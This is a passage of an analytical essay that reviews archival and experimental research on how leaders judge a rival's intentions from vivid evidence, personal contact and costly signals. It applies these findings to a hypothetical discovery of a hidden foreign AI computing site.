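Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, acknowledged that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the missile treaty he wanted, but still saw no proof that the Soviet Union had abandoned its aggressive designs. Reagan and Weinberger are the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison. At the start of the second term, Reagan's view of the Soviet Union was closer to Weinberger's than to Shultz's, but Weinberger then had much less contact with Soviet leaders than Reagan did. Their later disagreement is what one would expect if personal contact changes minds.

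Other explanations are possible. Weinberger was the more hawkish of the two from the start, and Yarhi-Milo notes that he may simply have rejected whatever contradicted his beliefs. He also thought the best guide to Gorbachev's intentions was his commitment to communism, which Gorbachev had not given up. The evidence about Weinberger is also thinner, because his private papers were still classified and Yarhi-Milo had to rely on memoirs and interviews. He left office in November 1987, before the withdrawal began, so he was judging it as a retired official looking back on his own record.

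The agencies saw Gorbachev's initiatives as a maneuver to slow American weapons programs, above all Reagan's missile defense project, while the Soviet economy recovered. The missile treaty did not impress them because they judged that it left the Soviet Union just as able to fight a nuclear war. They did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz had changed theirs. In November 1989, five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

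This fits the view that agencies judge intentions by counting weapons, since they had little to count. Gorbachev announced large cuts in conventional forces in December 1988, but American assessments of the military balance did not change until late 1989, after the Soviets had begun to carry them out. The fit is imperfect, because the agencies revised their view of Soviet aims a few months before their view of the balance, and the promise of cuts may have influenced them.

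The agencies' reasoning was also circular. They relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions to project how large Soviet forces would become, then used the projections as evidence of those intentions. They overestimated Soviet strategic forces in the 1980s, and Yarhi-Milo considers this overestimate an important reason they overstated Soviet hostility.

Reagan "essentially ignored those assessments," Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti. Shultz clashed repeatedly with Robert Gates of the CIA and later said he had little confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union.

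### Chamberlain and Hitler

Germany began the 1930s far weaker than Britain, but by the fall of 1936 British military intelligence was starting to rate the German arsenal as superior. Germany's rearmament alerted British ministers to the danger and limited their options, but they relied on other evidence when they argued about what Hitler wanted.

Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was among the first to be alarmed by Germany. By mid-1934 he had concluded that it was determined to revise the status quo in Eastern Europe. He relied partly on what Germany had done, but also on Hitler's writings and daily German speeches and broadcasts, most of which theorists would call cheap talk.

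When German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936, Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, concluded that Germany could not be trusted to keep treaties. Neville Chamberlain did not think the move revealed any wider ambition. He was prime minister when Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and he took the same view then. He thought Hitler's policy was to bring all Germans into the Reich, and seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia would have contradicted it.

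Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938, during the crisis over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister that, despite the hardness and ruthlessness he thought he saw in Hitler's face, he had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." He told the Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler, who had assured him that Germany did not want the rest of Czechoslovakia. Several colleagues thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence of his intentions.

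Lord Halifax, who had succeeded Eden as foreign secretary, was among those who changed their minds that month, though he had stayed in London during the meetings with Hitler. On 25 September he told the Cabinet that Hitler had conceded nothing and was dictating terms as if he had won a war. Chamberlain called Halifax's reversal "a horrible blow." If vivid evidence always made leaders more fearful, Chamberlain should have been the first to worry, because he had met Hitler in person.

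In the winter of 1938–39, Britain received intelligence that Hitler was considering an attack in the west. The reports led most of the Cabinet to doubt that his aims were limited. Chamberlain questioned the reports and preferred the word of his ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, who relied on Hitler's personal assurances. On 9 March 1939, Henderson still thought Hitler was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman.

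Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia six days later. By 18 March Chamberlain was telling the Cabinet that Britain could not rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders. In a letter to his sister, he explained that negotiating was pointless with a man who had "thrown all of his assurances to the wind." Halifax instead emphasized that Germany had for the first time used its shock tactics to dominate people who were not Germans.

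Meanwhile, the Chiefs of Staff judged the likelihood of war largely by calculating when Germany would be ready for it. In April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942. In November the military attaché in Berlin predicted war in the autumn of 1939, because the German army would be at its most efficient by then. As Yarhi-Milo says, the British evidence about agencies is weaker than the American, since political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job and the Chiefs had less occasion to discuss Hitler's aims.

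### What changed leaders' minds

Her overall assessment of how well each thesis fits looks like this.

| Explanation | Leaders and advisers | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities thesis | Weak fit | Good fit |
| Behavior thesis | Moderate fit | Weak fit |
| Selective attention thesis | Strong fit | Good fit |

The largest changes of opinion followed acts that were both costly and vivid, such as Afghanistan for Carter and the March 1939 invasion for Chamberlain. Reagan's change took longer, but it too depended on costly steps by a man he had come to know. Costly acts without a personal side had less effect on the leader. The Rhineland and Austria did not change Chamberlain's mind, and Ethiopia made Carter warier without convincing him that the Soviet Union was expansionist. The Geneva meeting did not persuade Reagan either, at a time when Gorbachev had yet to back up his words.

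The acts that changed minds were also more informative than the ones that didn't, so they don't show that cost and vividness reinforce each other. Chamberlain had said a year in advance that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would be inconsistent with Hitler's policy. If, to use made-up numbers, he gave a Hitler with limited aims a 2% chance of doing it anyway and an expansionist Hitler a 50% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 25. That would raise a 20% suspicion of expansionism to 86%, so even a perfectly calm prime minister would have changed his mind. The invasion of Afghanistan was similarly informative, because it was the first time the Soviet Union had used its own forces outside the Warsaw Pact to restore a friendly regime.

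Chamberlain and Carter each reacted to a breach of trust as well as to an invasion. Hitler gave Chamberlain an explicit assurance about Czechoslovakia and broke it within six months. Yarhi-Milo reports no such promise from Brezhnev about Afghanistan, but Carter believed he and Brezhnev had reached a frank understanding in Vienna, and wrote in his diary that the invasion showed the Soviets could not be trusted. Each leader had based a policy on his own judgment of the other leader, so the invasion was humiliating as well as dangerous.

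A broken assurance is also good evidence of a rival's intentions, apart from any emotion it provokes. Chamberlain had believed that Hitler's aims were limited largely because he trusted Hitler's word, so he lost his main reason for the belief when Hitler broke his word. Chamberlain's letters show that he was shaken, and Carter's reactions show that he was furious, but they don't show that either man would have drawn a different conclusion if he had felt nothing.

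The finding about arsenals is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on reading anyone's emotions. Across all three episodes, leaders rarely cited a rival's weapons as their main evidence of its intentions, while the agencies did so routinely. Reagan often said that nations arm because they mistrust each other, not the other way round. He and Shultz thought Soviet expansion in the 1970s was related to America's loss of nuclear superiority, but they took the expansion itself as the evidence of hostile aims.

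Agencies may have had good reason to defer to leaders on intentions, since leaders had met their rivals in person. Turner recalled that when he briefed Carter, he had to keep in mind that the president had met Brezhnev and he had not. Brzezinski complained that the agencies' work did little to help Carter understand what the Soviets were trying to do.

Personal impressions can also make a leader more suspicious. Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012), in *The Personal Touch*, illustrate this with the 1961 Vienna summit between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Their two main cases are again Chamberlain and Reagan, so the article is only a weak independent check on the later study. They present the article as a test of whether the idea is plausible.

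### Impressions of people and pictures of places

Yarhi-Milo's vivid evidence is mainly leaders' impressions of other leaders. She does not test how leaders respond when surveillance exposes a secret site, and her results do not establish that a satellite photograph would affect them the way a summit does.

There is reason to expect leaders to react differently to a photograph of a building than to a meeting with a rival. In a meeting, they watch their counterpart's expression, posture and tone of voice, which they value because these seem hard to fake. Yarhi-Milo connects this with Robert Jervis's idea of an index. A photograph offers no such cues. But if the rival's leader has personally denied that the building exists, the photograph becomes proof of a broken assurance. The archival cases are probably a fair guide to that situation, but they are much less help with a site that nobody ever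 promised not to build.

Among her cases, the intelligence about Hitler's plans in the winter of 1938–39 comes closest to a discovered secret. It worried most of the Cabinet, though no minister had learned it face to face. It did not convince Chamberlain, who had Hitler's personal word. One episode doesn't prove much, but it is a reason not to assume that leaders will always find a discovered secret more gripping than an assurance given in person.

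In a 2016 article with Austin Carson, listed in her curriculum vitae as *Clandestine Communication*, Yarhi-Milo turned to the signals states send and the inferences they draw when they compete through covert military action. Covert action is closer to the problem of hidden sites than summits are. Other scholars, including Marcus Holmes in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* and Nicholas Wheeler in *Trusting Enemies*, have continued to study personal contact between leaders.

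### How far to trust the study

All three episodes involve Western democracies judging autocracies. Yarhi-Milo explains that the records of nondemocratic governments are not good enough for this kind of research. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because a dictator has more freedom to act on a personal hunch but may also have fewer advisers willing to write down that the hunch is wrong. In every case, the observers already regarded the other country as a principal threat, so the study shows little about how a government first comes to see another as an enemy.

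Yarhi-Milo does not rate the participants' judgment, though she does call it extremely risky to rely on personal impressions. Chamberlain's confidence in his own impressions looks disastrous, Reagan's looks inspired, and the agencies were slow to see what Gorbachev was doing, but there are too few cases to show much about which method works better.

Process tracing has its own weakness, because people don't always know or admit why they changed their minds. A politician may talk about friendship because it makes a better story than missile counts. Chamberlain's letters to his sister are strong evidence because he wrote them within days of the events and had little reason to pretend. Reagan's memoirs are weaker evidence, since they appeared in 1990, when everyone knew how events had turned out. The agencies' documents raise a similar difficulty because many of the NIEs she cites were about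 Soviet strategic forces, and an author asked about missiles will naturally reason from missiles. However, she read only the passages on intentions, and a 1978 estimate that dealt more broadly with Soviet conduct also relied on the balance of power.

The book won prizes from Ohio State University's Mershon Center and the Diplomatic Studies Section of the International Studies Association. Haas, reviewing it in *Political Science Quarterly*, found its conclusions convincing. Glaser, whose argument about military buildups found little support in Yarhi-Milo's evidence on leaders, called it an important book. The publisher chose those remarks for its page, so they don't show what critics objected to. The online forum H-Diplo held a roundtable on the book, and Yarhi-Milo replied in July 2015.

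The hardest problem is separating the effect of vividness from the effects of everything that came with it. In September 1938, Chamberlain had seen a string of threatening German acts and no costly gesture of reassurance, so costly signals can't explain why he trusted Hitler. But he already believed that Hitler's aims were limited, so almost any civil conversation might well have reassured him. Reagan started out hostile, so his prior beliefs can't explain his growing trust, but costly signals might, because the trust grew during the same months as the treaty, the withdrawal and the reforms.

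Each case therefore rules out an explanation that the other leaves open, so it is plausible that the meetings had some effect of their own, but we can't tell how large it was. To measure it, a historian would need to compare two leaders with the same beliefs who learned the same thing about a rival, one in a meeting and the other from a memo, and such pairs are rare in the archives.

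## Psychology experiments on vivid evidence

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments in which they give two groups of people the same information, make it vivid for one group and dull for the other, and compare what the groups conclude. Archives rarely allow this kind of comparison. The experiments have produced conflicting results on whether vividness changes people's minds at all.

### Why vivid information ought to win

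In 1977 Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett studied how undergraduates decide which courses to take. According to Michal, Zhong and Shah's *When and why do people act on flawed science?* (2021), recommendations from a handful of other students influenced the decisions, but average ratings from hundreds did not. The averages were much better evidence, so the students made the same mistake as the Volvo buyer in Richards Heuer's example.

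Three years later, Nisbett and Lee Ross explained why this should happen often. Vivid information attracts more attention, and people think about it more and go over it afterwards, so it comes to mind more easily when they make a judgment (summarized in Smith and Shaffer 2000, *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*). This matters because people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. An official who can still picture a secret compound six months later, but has forgotten the inspectors' reports, will judge the rival by the compound.

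The course experiment is weak evidence for that mechanism, though. A student who recommends a course can give reasons that an average rating leaves out. People also tend to generalize too freely from small samples, and they might do so even if the sample came in a dull table.

### Early doubts

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the effect of vividness "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola's *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, 2016). Taylor and Thompson thought part of the problem was that researchers meant so many different things by vividness, with some just comparing a video with a printed text.

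Taylor and Thompson did conclude that a single case persuades people better than a generalization, according to *The Perceived And Actual Persuasiveness Of Different Types Of Inductive Arguments* (1998). In a later count of 19 experiments that compared the two directly, 13 favored the single case and 2 favored the generalization. But a case and a generalization differ in content as well as vividness, so these experiments have the same weakness as the one about courses.

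Taylor and Thompson also suggested why laboratory experiments might miss a real effect. Participants usually have nothing else to attend to, so even a dull message gets their full attention. Outside the laboratory, messages compete for attention, and a vivid one should have the advantage. Frey and Eagly (1993) tested this idea in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*. They played recordings to people who were free to ignore them, and the vivid versions were less memorable and less persuasive than the pallid ones. Apparently the colorful language and metaphors had distracted listeners from the argument. So it isn't safe to assume that a busy leader will be especially susceptible to vivid material.

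In 1988, Rebecca Collins, Taylor and two colleagues offered an explanation for why so many people believe in such a weak effect. In their two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than pallid ones, but the vivid messages did not change attitudes any more. People might therefore be mistaken in thinking that vividness makes a message more persuasive. The evidence that vividness made no difference to attitudes is thin, however. The experiment that Blondé and Girandola later included in their analysis had only 33 students, and its margin of error is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

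### How large the effect is

Blondé and Girandola combined the results of 43 experiments from 27 articles, with 7,575 participants in total. The experimenters randomly assigned people to a vivid or a pallid version of a message, then measured their attitudes, their intentions (what they themselves planned to do) or both. On average, vividness moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39 in the direction the message recommended. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

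These are small-to-medium effects. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the vivid version would have the more favorable attitude about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. The figure for intentions is about 61%.

If officials' estimates of the chance that a rival is hostile had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.31 would raise the average estimate by about 6 points. In the worked example above, an observer who ignored the inspections ended at 29% with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 for the hidden site and at 67% with a ratio of 8. A vividness effect of the size psychologists have measured would account for only a small part of that 38-point gap.

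Even these averages may be too high. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outlying results, each effect shrank by almost half, to 0.17 and 0.22. They considered their conclusion unchanged, and both effects were still statistically significant. They had also excluded experiments whose reports mentioned a non-significant result without the figures needed to calculate an effect, which probably removed some of the weakest results. Their plots were lopsided, as one would expect if researchers had left failed experiments unpublished. A formal test for this fell just short of significance, and they concluded that such a bias was unlikely, which seems too confident.

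The effect also varies a lot around the average. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalyzed the data on attitudes, along with data on 29 other choices that a persuader might face. For each, they calculated a *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar experiment would probably fall. Four of the comparisons are relevant to photographs and personal stories. In the table, a positive correlation means that the form named first was more persuasive, and a correlation of 0.15 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

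| Comparison | Experiments | Participants | Average correlation | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid or pallid message | 37 | 4,468 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Narrative or non-narrative message | 34 | 9,330 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Text with visual material or text alone | 20 | 2,452 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| Statistical or narrative evidence | 16 | 1,836 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |

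All four intervals include negative numbers, so in each case the form that does better on average will sometimes do worse. If the effects of vividness follow a bell curve, the pallid version would be more persuasive in about one in six new settings.

O'Keefe and Hoeken found that adding pictures to a text had an average effect indistinguishable from zero. The slight advantage they found for statistics over stories was also indistinguishable from zero, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 13 experiments to 2 in favor of the single case. But the two reviews covered different sets of experiments, and a count ignores the size of each effect.

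O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that two messages can both be persuasive even if they differ only slightly in persuasiveness. For example, a photograph of a compound and a line in a table might both convince a leader that the compound exists.

### What strengthens or weakens it

Blondé and Girandola looked for reasons the experiments disagreed. Vividness had more effect on attitudes where people remembered more of the message, as Nisbett and Ross would have predicted, but only eight experiments had the data to test this. Other research on memory is mixed. In 1980 Reyes, Thompson and Bower found that vividness affected people's judgments only after a delay. Shedler and Manis found in 1986 that photographs influenced both what people remembered and what they concluded, but that the memories did not explain the conclusions. If the finding about delay is right, a leader's estimate on the day of a discovery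 may be sounder than one made months later.

The effect on attitudes was also larger for positive topics than for negative ones. Every topic that Blondé and Girandola coded as positive was a product or service for sale, so the result may apply only to advertising rather than show that vivid bad news has less influence than people fear. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, argued that vividness can help persuasion, hurt it or have no effect, depending on how favorable the information in people's minds is. By that logic, a striking photograph of a compound would make a leader more suspicious if the leader first thought of an attack, but perhaps not if the leader first thought of a government protecting its chips from saboteurs.

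Personal testimony had a larger effect on what people planned to do than other kinds of vivid material, though this result is based on five experiments. This is another reason not to assume that leaders respond in the same way to a conversation at a summit, which is more like testimony, and a satellite picture.

Smith and Shaffer thought the effect of vivid images depended on whether they fit the argument. In their first experiment, 45 students read advice against smoking, drinking and overeating. The plain version said that alcohol slows people's reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid version used images that fit the argument, such as "bloody, bone-crushing accidents," while another used images that didn't, such as reactions slowing "to a snail's pace." Students who read the version with fitting images later recalled about 6.5 arguments on average, compared with about 4.2 for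 those who read either of the other versions.

The second experiment tested whether vividness makes people better or worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Smith and Shaffer gave 288 students strong and weak reasons why airlines should not publicize terrorist threats. One weak reason was that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. On a nine-point scale, strong arguments scored 2.6 points higher than weak ones when the images fit, 2.1 points higher in the plain version and 1.2 points higher when the images did not fit. Most of the difference between versions came from students who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Students who do enjoy it could tell strong arguments from weak ones in every version, though the difference between the two groups of students was not statistically significant.

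This complicates the idea that vividness is a source of error, because a well-chosen image may make people more discerning. Blondé and Girandola found no sign that fit mattered across 31 experiments, but they measured how far people agreed with a message, not how discerning they were. A photograph of cooling equipment fits an argument about how much computing a site can do, but not one about what the rival plans to do with the computing. A picture of armed guards may distract people from the rival's plans.

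### One bad case against the statistics

An anecdote describes a specific instance, while statistical evidence summarizes many instances numerically (Freling, 2014). *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Freling and colleagues, which found that anecdotes can persuade people more than statistics when the threat is severe and the decision is personal. A hidden AI cluster might well be a severe threat, but a president decides for a whole country, unlike a patient choosing a treatment, so it isn't clear from this finding whether anecdotes or statistics would persuade a president more.

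Fansher and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis by Zebregs and colleagues, in which statistics had more influence on attitudes and beliefs, while anecdotes had more influence on what people intended to do. If the same is true of governments, the exposure of a secret site could make a leader more eager to act against the rival without much changing the leader's beliefs about the rival's plans.

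Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest recent test, reported in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*. They told participants about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections relieved chronic headaches in 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some participants also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches persisted. Jamie had no side effects and was already counted among the 12.7% for whom the treatment failed, so the story added no information. It still made people think the injections were less effective, in three experiments with about 2,400 participants in total. A story about a patient who recovered had no effect beyond that of the statistics, and telling both stories did not reliably cancel the effect of the negative one.

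Line and colleagues then showed people a diagram of 100 small figures, with the one for Jamie circled. The diagram raised people's confidence in the treatment, but Jamie's story lowered it by as much as before. An agency that clearly charts a rival's record of compliance might therefore improve a leader's judgment without removing the influence of one bad discovery.

This result has a partly rational explanation. A reader who doesn't fully trust the trial will learn more from a failure than from a success, because the trial led everyone to expect success. Jamie's story was also short and not especially colorful, so the experiments tested the influence of a single bad case more than that of vividness.

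Anecdotes don't always have this effect. Michal and colleagues gave 87 students articles about flawed studies of teaching methods, with or without a story about a child to whom the finding applied. The story made no significant difference to how strong the students found the evidence or how willing they were to use the method. Their prior beliefs mattered more. They thought the evidence for tidy classrooms was weaker than the evidence for exercising while studying, yet they were more willing to tidy the classroom because it seemed more plausible to them. Prior beliefs may also explain why the missile treaty with Gorbachev did not impress Weinberger.

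### Brain scans and satellite photographs

A satellite photograph of a data center is a technical picture that looks like hard evidence, though most people can't interpret it without help. It isn't vivid in the way that a bloody accident is, and the closest thing psychologists have studied is the brain scan. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people found scientific information more credible when a brain image accompanied it. Many scholars took up the idea.

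In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) report that they tried to build on the result and failed. They then repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 subjects. When they combined their data with the original data, they found that the image had little or no influence.

Words may mislead people more than pictures do. Michal and colleagues cite research by Weisberg and others in which people accepted bad psychological explanations more readily when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience. So if a leader draws the wrong conclusion from a satellite photograph, the cause may be its expert-sounding caption.

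The comparison is limited because the brain images added nothing to the argument, so a sensible reader had no reason to respond to them. A satellite photograph is often the main evidence that a site exists, and seeing it should make a leader more confident that the site is there. The replications give reason to doubt that the look of a technical picture adds much beyond its content, but they don't test how people respond when the picture is itself the evidence.

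### From students to leaders

About four-fifths of the experiments that Blondé and Girandola collected used students, and about four-fifths took place in the United States. All but three were about health or things for sale. Frey and Eagly's experiment came closest to national security. It used the question of whether airlines should publicize terrorist threats. None of the experimenters asked participants to estimate how likely a foreign government was to be hostile.

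Leaders might be harder to sway than students. They have more reason to think carefully, staff who can remind them of the inspection record, and usually more than the one minute that Smith and Shaffer allowed for reading a message. Fansher and colleagues note that people often become less affected by anecdotes after hearing many, and a president who sees satellite pictures every week may react to a new one with less excitement than a student would.

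But experimenters have mostly made information vivid with adjectives, stories and pictures, and their experiments have not produced anything like Carter's anger at Brezhnev or Chamberlain's humiliation by Hitler. A leader who has staked a career on an agreement with the rival may react far more strongly to a photograph of a secret compound than students have to health leaflets. Leaders are also older than students, and Blondé and Girandola found that vividness had more effect on the plans of older participants, though only six experiments had data on this.

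Staff can worsen the problem as well as reduce it, because they decide what a leader sees. If Collins and colleagues were right that people overestimate how persuasive vivid material is, an adviser who wants a strong response will put the photograph on the first page of the briefing and the inspection record in an annex. An adviser who fears such a response may leave the photograph out. In either case, the leader could reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the adviser's belief about vividness determined which evidence the leader read.

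## Survey experiments on costly signals and satellite revelations

Few of the experiments on vividness concerned foreign policy, but political scientists have run others in which people judge how a foreign government will act. Participants typically read a short story about two countries in a dispute. The researchers randomly vary a detail, such as whether one country has given something up to back its threat, and ask how likely that country is to carry the threat out.

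### Members of the Knesset

Critics had questioned whether costly signals work, and there was little direct evidence that real leaders understand them as the theory assumes. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) gave a survey experiment to members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and compared their answers with the public's. Both sinking costs and tying hands affected how resolved a country seemed to the legislators and to the public.

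How credible the legislators found a signal varied with their foreign policy dispositions, meaning their general outlook on dealing with other countries, but not with their military or political experience. If the same is true elsewhere, more experience of either kind won't necessarily make leaders better at reading a rival's signals.

These results can be reconciled with Yarhi-Milo's archival study, in which leaders often paid little attention to costly acts. A survey experiment shows respondents a single signal, so it tests whether legislators can use a costly signal once somebody has pointed it out. Reagan had to decide for himself what to notice among a missile treaty, a list of exit permits, several long conversations with Gorbachev and a stack of intelligence estimates. A president could answer the survey question as the theory predicts and still, in office, think mostly about the conversations.

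The experiment also measured judgments of resolve, while the archival study examined judgments of aims. The costly signals in the two studies overlap only partly, since the archival study left out public statements that tie a leader's hands.

The studies all show policymakers interpreting the same evidence differently. Carter and Vance drew different conclusions from the invasion of Afghanistan, as Reagan and Weinberger did from the missile treaty, and the Knesset members disagreed about how much the same signal meant.

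Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, came closer to a leader's real problem with a conjoint experiment, which lets researchers vary many features of a case at once and estimate how much each affects people's judgments. Ordinary citizens judged a country's resolve largely by its capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. They also thought democracies less resolved than autocracies. A group of elite decision makers agreed with the American public about democracies and interpreted costly signals similarly.

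So people can take account of costly signals even when they have other evidence. Respondents also gave a lot of weight to capabilities, which leaders in the archives rarely cited as their main evidence of a rival's intentions. The likely reason is again that the question was about resolve. A strong army is a good reason to expect a country to stand firm, but a poor guide to what it wants. By the same logic, discovering a large hidden AI cluster could reasonably make a rival look more likely to stand firm in a dispute without making it look more hostile.

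The size of the effects in such studies probably depends on how much context the scenarios give. Ryan Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, repeated and extended a range of survey experiments with different amounts of background. Telling people that a scenario was hypothetical made no substantive difference, but adding detail about the context weakened the effects. A real crisis has far more context than any survey, so costly signals may matter less in government than they do in experiments. The same presumably applies to a satellite photograph, which a leader would see alongside much other information.

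### How high the price has to be

Quek has tested costly signals in two ways, and the people receiving them did not always respond as the theory predicts. In experiments he published in 2016, participants played a game for rewards, either online or in a laboratory with a sample from MIT. One player could threaten another and could pay a sunk cost to back up the threat. Quek randomly gave some of the players making threats more resolve than others. Those with more resolve were more likely to pay, so the payment was evidence of resolve. But the players who received threats were as likely to back down without the payment as with it. Threats without the payment deterred 51% of recipients online and 56% in the laboratory.

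The payment in those games was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Quek's later study, run in December 2017, compared costs of different sizes. He recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one of Quek's four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly." They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

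| Kind of cost | Costless | Low cost | High cost | Rise from costless to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 (not statistically significant) |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

For three of the four kinds, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a costless one. Fearon had suggested a reason for this. A country that sends a small signal when it could have sent a large one may reveal the limits of its resolve. Reducible costs were the exception. They made the threat more credible even when they were low, perhaps because people could see that X would get its money back by going to war.

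The low price may also explain why receivers ignored the payments in the earlier games. They were wrong to do so there, because resolved players were more likely to pay. Together, the two studies suggest that people respond more readily to the size of a cost than to who would have been willing to pay it, although the likelihood ratio depends on the latter. People may therefore give too little credit to a government that lets a foreign engineer read an electricity meter and too much to one that spends $200 billion.

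Installment costs did worst, which is discouraging for inspection agreements because their burdens recur every year. Quek thinks people discount future costs. Participants may also have doubted that X would keep paying, though the story stated that it would. But the study concerned threats, and people might think differently about installments that a country pays to reassure others.

All four groups in the costless column read about a threat that cost X nothing, so their average ratings should have been about the same, but they range from 3.11 to 4.45. Quek assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the wording. The tied-hands group read that X would pay "a cost of 0" if it fulfilled its threat, and some may have taken this to mean that the war itself would cost nothing. The reducible-cost group read that X would get back a value of 0, which may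 have made the war seem pointless.

That gap of 1.34 points is larger than the effect of a high cost for every kind of cost except reducible costs. It also means that the effect for reducible costs looks especially large partly because they started from the lowest rating. When the cost was high, they scored 4.95, barely above the 4.91 for tied hands. If a few words can matter this much to people reading a three-sentence story, the official who drafts a leader's briefing on a rival's concessions has considerable influence over how the leader interprets them.

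### Signals of good intentions

Most of this research is about threats, but an observer weighing a rival's restraint against its secret compound needs to know how people respond to reassurance. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates. A computer paired them and assigned each one to be benign or hostile. Benign players earned the most, $1, when both sides cooperated, while hostile players earned the most by betraying a partner who cooperated. Anyone whose partner betrayed them earned nothing.

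Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. They played two rounds, with first-round stakes ranging from one-fifth to twice those of the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and stated how confident they were. They earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

Yoder and Haynes tested a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who argued that two benign states can always build trust, however suspicious they are at first, if they begin with a suitable test. The test must be important enough that a hostile state would rather cheat immediately than pretend to be benign, but not so important that a benign state is afraid to take part.

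The signals worked much as Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were benign, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. If half of all players were benign, a benign player was less than 1.5 times as likely as a hostile one to cooperate at the lowest stakes, and almost 6 times as likely at the highest. In the worked example above, a benign state was 4 times as likely as a hostile one to allow inspections. Participants' trust also rose more after a partner had taken a bigger risk. But benign players became less willing to take the risk as the stakes rose, so benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate.

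Kydd's model predicted the effect of suspicion less well. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, pairs in which both players were benign still failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. No player saw a photograph or felt betrayed by a friend, and everyone knew the true odds. So low initial trust can be enough, without a vivid discovery, to explain why a government refuses to be reassured by a rival's concessions.

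Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, studied reassurance in the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. In two survey experiments on the American public, the people who needed reassurance the least were the most likely to change their minds, so the signal increased disagreement. Kertzer and the Rathbuns link this to *motivated skepticism*, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and dismiss evidence that doesn't.

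Their explanation is plausible, but people's beliefs can also diverge without any bias. Suppose one person thinks there is a 95% chance that Iran is hostile and another thinks there is a 50% chance. If both apply the same likelihood ratio of 0.25 to the deal, the first person's estimate falls to 83% and the second's to 20%, so the gap grows from 45 percentage points to 63.

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek used an experiment to test the effect of asking members of the public in China and the United States to look at things from the rival's side. The security dilemma is the danger that each side takes defensive steps without realizing how threatening they look to the other. The researchers found evidence of this way of thinking in the responses, especially among Chinese participants. Taking the rival's perspective changed people's policy preferences,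 but often toward escalation. A leader who takes the rival's perspective might understand that the rival hid its chips out of fear, and then worry about what a frightened government will do next.

### Groups, haste and expertise

Leaders seldom judge a rival on their own, so Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes compared groups with individuals in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025). The groups started with significantly higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when new information arrived, whether or not it was a costly signal.

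If groups treat intentions the same way, the order in which evidence arrives could matter as much as its vividness. A cabinet that formed its opinion of a rival when it learned of a secret compound might give too little weight to later concessions. In the case imagined at the start, though, the rival accepted limits a year before anyone found the compound. A cabinet that had already decided the rival was sincere might give too little weight to the discovery.

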